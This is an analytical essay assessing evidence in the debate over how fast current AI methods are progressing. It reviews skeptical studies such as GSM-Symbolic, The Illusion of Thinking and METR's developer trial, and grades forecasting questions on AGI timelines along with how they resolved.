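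The second half of the Yang–Mills problem, the mass gap, may also be a good test. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, called OpenAI's existence proof a very important milestone but noted that it built on a research program from the 1980s. He thinks ten researchers as good as the program's author, Tadeusz Balaban, would have completed the work by the 1990s. He sees no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off" (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*). If a model solved it soon, skeptics would find it much harder to argue that AI only completes what people have begun.

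### Where no program can check the answer

In mathematics, software can reject thousands of a model's wrong arguments within seconds or hours. (Whether a model that depends on such a checker still belongs to the current paradigm is a separate question.) But a biologist has to run an experiment to find out whether an enzyme does what a model predicts. Each experiment takes time and materials and may give an ambiguous result, so testing thousands of wrong guesses would be prohibitively expensive.

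The best-known claim of an AI discovery in biology from 2026 is disputed. On 23 September, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* If the group is right, people supplied at least part of what Anthropic presented as a discovery. As in the Navier–Stokes dispute, searching the published literature wouldn't have revealed this. Companies that claim a discovery may now have to show what their models could have learned from users' private work.

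Research on AI itself falls between mathematics and biology in how easily it can be checked, because software can test whether code runs but not whether an experiment answers its question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on rival answers to their own questions. Even so, the agents could do the work that software can test but did not satisfy the people who knew the problems best, two months before another model solved Navier–Stokes.

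Success in mathematics is therefore a poor basis for predicting when AI will discover drugs or materials without human help. It is a better guide to progress in fields where answers are quick and cheap to check, including dangerous ones such as breaking into computers.

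## Which results since 2024 are cited for skepticism, and how have they held up?

Researchers at Apple argued that language models couldn't really do grade-school math. Less than two years later, an AI system proved the Navier–Stokes result. Skeptics still cite the Apple paper, along with later evidence that progress is slowing and that AI helps less at work than its users believe. Some of this evidence is out of date, and much of the rest supports a narrower claim than people usually cite it for.

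### Grade-school math with the details changed

GSM8K is a popular set of over 8,000 short math problems, and models may have seen some of its test questions in training. To check, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. A model that works out the answers should score about the same on the originals and the new versions. Most of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

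The researchers also added clauses that sounded relevant but had no effect on the correct answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and "five of them were a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
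|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and aren't capable of genuine logical reasoning.

The results on questions with new names and numbers were never strong support for skepticism. GPT-4o's score fell by only a tenth of a point. The researchers were also struck by how much scores varied between sets of 100 questions, but chance alone would produce that variation. GPT-4o-mini answered 91.7% of questions correctly, and a model with that accuracy should typically vary by about 2.8 points between sets. It varied by 2.0. The paper now acknowledges that the drops from the original questions aren't statistically significant under a test that other researchers consider more suitable.

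The irrelevant clauses caused drops in accuracy far too large to be chance. The study didn't test people, and some schoolchildren would probably subtract the small kiwis too, because they learn to expect every number in a word problem to matter. Other mistakes are harder to excuse. For example, one problem listed current prices, mentioned that they had been 10% lower last year, and asked what Liam should pay now, and o1-preview calculated the total using last year's prices.

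Newer models lose little accuracy when only the names and numbers in a problem change. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) found that most of their 14 models lost between 0.5 and 3.5 points after such changes, with GPT-5 losing 1.3 at its default setting. When they also rewrote the story, for example by turning a spreading plague into a spreading rumor, GPT-5 lost 7.6 points even though the calculation stayed the same. But they had discarded many of the rewrites on which three older models agreed, which probably left harder questions, so selection may explain some of that loss.

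Irrelevant clauses still make models less accurate on word problems. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to write new clauses of this kind and compared them with filler sentences of the same length. The clauses lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, filler containing a number lowered it by five to seven, and filler without numbers made no measurable difference. Models seem to be distracted by any stray number, and more so by one that looks useful.

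Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, found a related weakness after expanding the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash performed well despite irrelevant context, but all four models did poorly on questions with an impossible premise, usually calculating an answer instead of pointing out the problem. They also made errors when given conflicting instructions, though these errors may reflect which instructions a model follows as much as how well it reasons.

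Singh and Golsefid tested no models released in 2026, so their results can't show how much of the weakness remains in the latest systems. The broader claim that language models can't reason logically is much harder to defend now that Gemini 3.1 Pro plans almost as well with random names as with familiar ones.

### Why did reasoning models collapse on longer puzzles?

Apple's second paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* by Parshin Shojaee, Mehrdad Farajtabar and colleagues, tested models trained to write out long reasoning. It used four puzzles that researchers can make longer without changing the rules. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has

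2ⁿ − 1

moves, which is 127 for seven disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

Each model made 25 attempts at each size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the seven-disk puzzle a little under 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disk one. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, though they were well under their output limit. They did no better when they were given the algorithm and only had to follow it.

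Accumulating errors don't explain such a sudden collapse. If every move carried the same independent risk of error, a model that succeeded 80% of the time over 127 moves would succeed about 64% of the time over 255.

Marcus wrote in Communications of the ACM that the results support what he has argued since 1998, that neural networks generalize within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it. He granted that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but replied that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability.

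The River Crossing puzzle supports his argument better. Pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in River Crossing, and it failed even a version with an 11-move solution. Farajtabar and colleagues suspect that examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web.

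### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. He pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat that holds three people can't get six or more pairs across. The Apple researchers had nevertheless counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures.

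Lawsen also blamed limits on output length. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens can list the moves for 12 disks (about 41,000 tokens) but not for 13 (about 82,000). The limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that models were ending their answers early. Some had written that they would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

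When he asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, the models did very well, though he ran too few trials to be sure. Even a larger trial would not have shown whether the models could carry out the moves themselves, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that they could have remembered.

The Apple researchers responded by removing the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their main conclusion, which had decent evidence behind it. With eight disks, models typically made their first wrong move around move 40, so the failures weren't just correct answers cut short.

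Independent researchers then found that each side was partly right. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro work through the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removed the need for a long answer. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together started to struggle at four disks, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

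In River Crossing, however, the same model reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four people, which can take 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The Apple researchers reply that a larger boat fundamentally changes the puzzle. That is true, but it also supports Lawsen's point that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

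*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025) reported a flawless solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A model working alone would need to make fewer than one error per 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of doing this. The system instead handled each move as a separate task and used votes among model outputs to catch mistakes. Much of its reliability came from this software, and the model didn't have to discover the strategy. Still, developers can evidently build a reliable system from a model that makes errors if the work divides into steps this small.

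Later models have also gone far beyond 100 or 200 moves without such help. GPT-5 produced its valid 1,729-step elevator plan in one attempt with no tools. The Apple paper therefore described a real weakness of early-2025 models but didn't find a fixed limit on the method. The weakness may remain, and *LEAD* (2026) still uses two of Apple's puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, to study how models carry out a strategy they have been given.

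### Did GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 show diminishing returns?

In 2025, two OpenAI releases disappointed many people who had expected larger jumps. GPT-4.5, released in February, was much larger than its predecessors but not correspondingly more capable. GPT-5 followed in August. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, cited GPT-5 as one of several signs that scaling was yielding diminishing returns. Another was the view of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, that the benefits of scaling up pre-training had leveled off. Bouchard put the chance of AGI within seven years well below 0.1%.

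GPT-4.5 is fairly good evidence of diminishing returns from pre-training alone. Much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning and from more computation at the time of use, so it doesn't refute that. But it counts heavily against the idea that the whole paradigm was stalling, because later models soon doubled GPT-5's 50% time horizon, solved many more of the disguised planning problems and completed far more of the Remote Labor Index projects.

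GPT-5 may also have looked disappointing because people compared it with o3, which OpenAI had released only four months earlier. Companies now release models so often that each step can look small even when the change over a year is large.

Short tests can hide progress too. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that small gains in accuracy on single steps can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. If errors are independent and the model can't repair them, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is

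H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

where p is its accuracy on each step. Raising p from 99% to 99.5% barely shows on a test of single steps but doubles H from 69 to 138. The paper's own tasks are artificial, and it acknowledges that doing better on them is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in the comments on Bouchard's essay. Bouchard expects some later method to lead to AGI but thinks it couldn't go from conception to a working system within seven years. Byrnes replied that an accurate prediction of what language models could do by 2025 would have sounded absurd in 2018. The comparison makes it risky to treat doubts about language models as a reason to expect decades of safety, though it doesn't show that these models will lead to AGI.

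### Have agents improved more slowly than expected?

In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that agents had advanced more slowly than he had expected. The remark deserves some weight because he is spending heavily on AI and has little reason to play down its progress. But he didn't quantify his expectations, so we can't tell how large the shortfall was, and his remark may partly reflect Meta's experience with its own models. He also made it before the release of GPT-6 Astra, which came out less than two months later.

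Ramez Naam calculates from OpenAI's internal data that the 80% horizon on the company's real research tasks stayed near 15 minutes from January to July 2026. If he is right, agents got no better at doing work reliably enough that people could stop checking it, even though their scores on many public tests rose quickly. This is probably the skeptics' best evidence from 2026, because the tasks come from people who wanted the work done.

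OpenAI, by contrast, estimates that its agents' unaided success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. Most of the gains could have come after July, but both findings could also be true of the same months. If the 80% horizon stayed at 15 minutes while success on three-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%, the 50% horizon would grow from about an hour to about two hours and 20 minutes on the kind of curve METR uses. Agents would then be getting better at hard tasks without becoming more reliable on easy ones.

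The mix of tasks may also have changed, because researchers tend to give agents harder or vaguer work as the agents improve. That would hold down the success rate even if the agents improved at every kind of task. OpenAI could check this by giving its newest agents a fixed sample of the January tasks. Without such a check, it is reasonable to infer from the numbers that the agents' ability stayed flat, but this has not been measured directly.

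### The developers who thought they were faster

METR's 2025 trial is the most careful of the well-known studies of AI at work. Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it.

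Skeptics often cite the slowdown, as Bouchard does. The study tested AI in unusually difficult conditions, because the developers already knew their large codebases in detail and had high standards. They used AI tools from early 2025. The result is good evidence that benchmark scores overstated how much those tools helped such developers, but it is weak evidence about less experienced programmers or later models.

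METR reported a follow-up in February 2026. Developers from the first study now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough to allow for a slowdown of up to 9%, but not one of 19%. The true benefit may be larger than these estimates because some developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR decided it needed a different study design.

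The developers' mistaken belief that they were faster may be the more lasting result. Their estimates were off by about 39 percentage points, even though they had just done the work. Anyone who reports that AI has doubled their productivity could be making the same mistake, including staff at AI companies who estimate how much their own models speed up research.

### Did 95% of company AI projects fail?

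*The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from the NANDA project at MIT, became famous for claiming that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite it as evidence that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns, which they find hard to reconcile with claims that AGI has arrived.

The method is too weak to support such a precise figure. The researchers relied on 52 interviews, a survey of 153 business leaders and a review of publicly announced projects. They counted a project as a success only if it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, and many companies don't measure either well enough to know. According to the report, 60% of organizations had looked at specialized AI tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into regular use, so one pilot in four succeeded, not one in 20. General chatbots did much better, and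 about 40% of organizations had put them to use.

The report attributes the failures to tools that don't remember feedback or adapt to how a company works, which is close to Patel's complaint that models don't learn on the job. But NANDA develops technology for agents that are supposed to remember and adapt, so it had an interest in that explanation.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise overall productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is a forecast, so citing it as evidence that AI has limited abilities comes close to assuming the conclusion. The more recent McKinsey survey better supports the claim that companies have been slow to benefit, because the share of respondents reporting any effect on earnings was unchanged at 37%.

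### More code, but not as many more products

In September 2026, MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* described a study of software development by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. AI increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

A bottleneck could explain much of this gap. Suppose coding is a share s of the work behind a release, and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast without affecting anything else. Output then rises by a factor of

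1 / (1 − s + s/2.8)

For this to equal 1.3, s must be about 36%. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise output by only about 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and fix what went wrong. The calculation is rough, since 180% is the largest increase in the study and some of the extra code may have been worthless.

If AI research has similar bottlenecks, faster coding alone won't set off the rapid self-improvement that many proponents expect. But the share of the work that AI speeds up isn't fixed, and agents are starting to take on reviewing and testing as well. The study is therefore better evidence of how much AI has accelerated software development so far than of how much it eventually could.

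### Sorting the results

The last column shows whether a result is evidence about what current methods can achieve or only about adoption, meaning how people and companies use AI. Some studies appear twice because a narrow version of a result can still hold after developers' progress has made the broad version outdated.

| Result | Status in late 2026 | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers in math problems sharply lower scores | Overtaken | What the methods can reach |
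| Reasoning models can't get past 100 to 200 moves | Overtaken as a fixed limit | What the methods can reach |
| GPT-5's reception showed that progress was stalling | Overtaken | What the methods can reach |
| AI makes experienced developers 19% slower | Overtaken | Adoption |
| Irrelevant clauses lower math scores | Standing, but little tested on the newest models | What the methods can reach |
| Larger pre-training runs alone bring diminishing returns | Standing | What pre-training alone can reach |
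| Developers misjudge how much AI helps them | Standing | Adoption |
| Coding activity has grown much more than software releases | Standing | Adoption, and perhaps the speed of AI research |
| The 80% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks stayed flat | Disputed | What the methods can reach dependably |
| Agents advanced more slowly than Zuckerberg expected | Disputed, with no stated baseline | What the methods can reach, but only weakly |
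| 95% of company AI projects brought no return | Disputed because of its method | Adoption |

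## How have forecasting questions on these signposts been written and resolved?

Expert panels mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on the forecasting questions that have resolved, while many of the boldest public claims proved too optimistic. The best-known question about AGI is still open, and some of its conditions are now so outdated that it is hard to know what an answer would mean.

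### Four tasks from 2020

Metaculus opened its question on "weakly general AI" in January 2020. The original text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires one system to do four things that a typical college-educated person finds easy:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for a chatbot that judges can't tell from a person in typed conversation
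- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big"
- match the 75th percentile of students on the math section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s Atari game of keys, ladders and traps, from the screen image, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

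The system must also be "unified" enough to, for example, explain its SAT answers or describe what is happening in the game. This rule excludes bundles of specialized programs, which were a reasonable concern in 2020. A modern chatbot that reads images and uses tools would probably satisfy the rule.

The Loebner contest last ran in 2019. Jones and Bergen's experiments might be an acceptable substitute, but someone would have to decide whether they qualify. The SAT condition may be impossible to confirm for any leading model. Companies don't publish their training data, and they train on much of the web, which contains far more than ten SAT exams. Montezuma's Revenge was hard for earlier programs because it awards points so rarely, but, as with Pokémon FireRed, a language model may have been trained on a walkthrough.

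A credible statement from the developers that their system could do all this is enough, without a demonstration. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote.

### How the date moved back while scores rose

In August 2025 the median forecast was April 2027. By July 2026 it was August 2028, although models had since reached the top of one benchmark after another. On 26 October 2026 Metaculus showed a forecast of 3 September 2027, with about 1,800 forecasters.

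A question with several conditions resolves only when a system has met all of them, so better scores on some of the tests may not bring the resolution date closer. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on "no" because of the condition involving the video game Montezuma's Revenge and the rule that a single unified system must meet every condition.

The passage of time probably explains more of the shift. In mid-2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) put a 25% chance on a date before 28 December 2025, 50% before 2 May 2027 and 75% before 9 May 2030. By late July 2026, roughly 36% of that probability was on dates that had passed without a resolution. Without that 36%, the median of the remaining probability falls around the first half of 2029. A forecaster who had learned only that the question was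 still open should therefore have moved their median even later than August 2028. So forecasters seem to have become more optimistic even though their median got later.

The forecast from late 2024 supports the same conclusion. Metaculus then had a median of 14 October 2026 and an upper quartile of 8 May 2029. Once the median date had passed, the old upper quartile became the midpoint of the remaining probability, but the actual median that month was 20 months earlier.

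The October forecast also has a lower quartile of 23 September 2026, a date already a month in the past. Some forecasters may not have updated their forecasts. Others may think that a model already announced will qualify, because the question resolves to the date when the winning system was first publicly described, even if judges approve it later.

### A stricter question with a model car

Metaculus also asks about the "first general AI system". Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records the rules. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges use text, images and audio to try to expose it as a machine. It must also be able to assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions, average at least 90% on the MMLU exam questions, and do well on programming problems at the first attempt. In one respect this question is easier to satisfy than the "weak" one, because one successful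 demonstration is enough for each of the Turing test and the car assembly.

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the median was 2057 in mid-2022 and October 2031 a year later. It barely moved over the next three years and was October 2032 in July 2026. By 26 October 2026 it was 8 November 2030, with half the probability between March 2028 and October 2036.

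The car condition makes this question a poor warning of danger, for the same reason that the coffee test is a poor one. Neither question's resolution depends on how developers built the winning system, so it wouldn't show whether the current paradigm was enough.

### What the expert panel means by AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and others in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the April and May 2026 round. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost at most five times as much as the human labor.

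The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

The 2050 forecast assumes that agreement comes this century, which leaves out a 20% chance that it doesn't. Journalists could easily drop that condition and report that "experts expect AGI in 2050". For the overall probability to reach 50%, the conditional forecast has to reach 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). Experts' conditional forecasts were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the date with even odds overall is around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different questions.

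The gap between 2050 and Metaculus's 2030 is also weak evidence that the experts are more skeptical, because a system could pass exams, build the car and fool a judge for two hours while still being worse than a good accountant at accounting. Even the institute's announcement is inconsistent about the threshold, which a footnote describes as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

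### Panels that were too slow

When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was one and a half hours. Respondents in the same round expected it to be about three and a half hours at the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Claude Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes.

In an earlier round, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. Soon afterwards GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

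The set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so the result is limited evidence of five years of progress in a few weeks. The previous leaders had solved one each, and three different problems between them. By a standard calculation, five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. The problems also change over time, so later scores could be lower, though the question resolves on the best score. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives 53% for the end of 2025, and the forecast was too low on either figure.

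The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, with 169 participants, provides better evidence because it covered more questions. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated scores on three other benchmarks. However, *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no relationship between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risk.

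Forecasters who follow AI closely did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for two of five benchmarks were almost exactly right, but they underestimated the leading companies' revenue by about half. Respondents with longer timelines were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those with shorter ones.

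### Grading individual forecasters

*2025 in AI predictions* marked Marcus right about the tasks in his bet with Brundage. It also graded Musk's claim that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" by the end of 2025 as mostly false, and marked as wrong a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Marcus has been wrong too. Todd notes that Marcus dismissed a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as "pure fantasy", though it anticipated AI's progress in mathematics.

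Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI, while *2025 in AI predictions* found that most forecasts for that year overestimated it. Both can be right because they collected different forecasts. Todd relied largely on panels that had to answer the organizers' questions. *2025 in AI predictions* collected striking public claims, and acknowledges that people who make such claims are more likely to expect rapid progress.

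The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a change expected in 12 months would take about 18. Todd cites a later estimate of 70 to 90%. The 65% average combines very different results. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The estimated speedup from AI coding tools lowered the score, partly because METR's 2025 trial led the group to think it had set the starting point too high, which it says arguably makes the grade too harsh. A 65% score still counts against the scenario's timing, but a forecast that progress would stall would have done much worse.

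In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who came third in the survey of 421 people, published her forecasts for the year on Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By early March she thought her forecast was much too low, and her new guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

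She also listed five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones to which she gave about a 20% chance. By her review of 13 August, AI had completed two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of that year's mathematical olympiad. Whether it could organize a birthday party for 20 children was "unclear". Of the harder tasks, AI had completed one "in spirit", writing a publishable mathematics paper, but it was far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests. She judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. But the Planned Obsolescence review warns that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to suit AI.

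### How the questions came out

In the last column, "proponents" means that AI did better than forecast or that a proponent's prediction came true, and "skeptics" means the reverse. The column does not show how strong the evidence is.

| Question | Asked | Forecast | Outcome | Side favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2022 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Yes | Proponents |
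| AI smarter than any single human by end of 2025 (Musk) | 2024 | "Probably" | Mostly false | Skeptics |
| An OpenAI reasoning model solves a Millennium problem in 2025 | 2024 | 60% (one forecaster) | No | Skeptics |
| When AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem | December 2024 | About 2054 (over 1,000 researchers) | Apparently September 2026 | Proponents |
| Best FrontierMath score in 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | 40% | 40.7% | Neither |
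| Best SWE-bench Verified score in 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | 88% | 80.9% | Skeptics, but the test was faulty |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | $16 billion a year | $30.4 billion | Proponents |
| No system solves more than four Marcus–Brundage tasks by end of 2025 (Marcus) | 2025 | Yes | Correct | Skeptics |
| AI writes 90% of code within six months (Amodei) | 2025 | Yes | False | Skeptics |
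| Best LiveCodeBench Pro Hard score in 2026 | Late 2025 | 14% | At least 33% | Proponents |
| Hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad (Cotra) | January 2026 | About 80% | Yes | Proponents, slightly |

The two rows on Millennium problems show how much a deadline matters. The forecaster who gave 60% was wrong, but only by about nine months if the Navier–Stokes proof stands, while the researchers' median was wrong by 28 years. Similarly, Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved "no", but by September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to Todd.

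### Why questions go wrong

SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was found to be flawed before some forecasts about it had resolved. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% for mid-2025, and *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found the best score at 82% in late September. Ren and Khoja gave an 85% chance of a score above 90% by August 2026. But in February 2026 OpenAI abandoned the benchmark after finding that at least 59.4% of 138 problems it audited had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that solved every problem correctly might still lose up to 16 points. Some forecasters who seemed too optimistic may therefore have been right about the models' abilities.

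A question can also become impossible to resolve when a company drops the measure it depends on. The 421 forecasters predicted whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI deleted that category from its safety framework, so the organizers had to void the question.

Forecasting questions sometimes leave out the answer a skeptic would give. A 2025 post argued that a Forecasting Research Institute survey had a major flaw because panelists had to choose between three scenarios for 2030, and even the slowest described something close to AGI.

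Other questions depend on judgment. One in the 2022 tournament will resolve on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030. In December 2025 Ren and Khoja gave a 60% chance that AI would "meaningfully outperform" most trained people at forecasting geopolitical events by the end of November 2026. They contrasted this with a prediction in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*, that it wouldn't happen for at least a decade. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup on 5 September. Others came second and fifth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes a similar claim, but Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new models with human forecasts collected once,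 in 2024. "Most trained people" is a much lower standard than superforecasters, so "yes" seems the better answer for Ren and Khoja's prediction. However, the cup wasn't limited to geopolitics, and someone still has to decide what "meaningfully" means.

The easiest fault to fix is that nobody runs the test. Cotra suspects agents might already be able to organize the birthday party, but only with more setup and expense than the party is worth. Montezuma's Revenge may have the same problem, since a company gains little from having an AI system play a 1980s game under rules from 2020. Some of the roughly 1,800 people who have forecast when a system will meet Metaculus's conditions could pay for an attempt.

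## Which observations tell the two sides apart?

A forecasting question can resolve cleanly and still have a likelihood ratio near 1 if both sides expected the answer. Popular questions seem to do badly on this measure. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers would change the participants' views about AI risk. In a comparison described by the Forecasting Research Institute, the average such question resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as the most active AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The estimates came from only eight superforecasters and concerned human extinction, so the exact factor of nine means little for the dispute over current AI paradigms.

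Even careful interviewing is unlikely to produce one decisive question. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues point out that if a single question could greatly narrow a large disagreement, the people involved would probably already disagree less.

### Results that both sides expected

In the Asterisk essay of November 2025, both groups expected high benchmark scores and thought a single system might achieve them without special tuning for each test. When models then reached the top of one benchmark after another, that result was about equally likely on either group's view. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 surprised Chollet, but Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed for such a score. They had also explained that it wouldn't impress them, because they doubt that benchmarks measure how easy real work is to automate.

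Continued mistakes are just as uninformative. If proponents give a 90% chance that AI will still fail at some simple errands in 2026, and skeptics give 99%, the likelihood ratio of such a failure is 0.91 (proponents to skeptics).

Slow adoption doesn't tell the two sides apart either. Both expected industries to hand over tasks gradually, as companies became convinced that AI was reliable and rebuilt their procedures around it. AI Futures Project rejects the idea that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists, but nobody has such systems yet. McKinsey's finding that the share of firms reporting an effect on earnings hadn't moved therefore fits both views.

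Some events would be strong evidence if they happened but are only weak evidence if they don't. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recalls Narayanan saying he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Suppose proponents had given this a 10% chance and skeptics 1%. Its arrival would have been 10 times as likely on the proponents' view as on the skeptics', but its absence by the end of the period would be about 0.91 times as likely (0.9 divided by 0.99). Rosenberg and colleagues suggest looking for more of these "red and green flags", but someone who watches only for unlikely events will usually learn little.

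### One result, three ratios

Other results surprised some skeptics far more than others. The ratios below are illustrative, not measured. A ratio above 1 favors proponents over the version of skepticism in that column. The last column is for skeptics who think the missing ability is learning on the job, so those who think AI lacks a world model would need a different column.

| Result | Progress levels off | Tools stay narrow and unreliable | Learning on the job is missing |
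|---|---|---|---|
| Models saturate older benchmarks | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Models pass a five-minute Turing test | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Models still make simple mistakes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Few firms report effects on earnings | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
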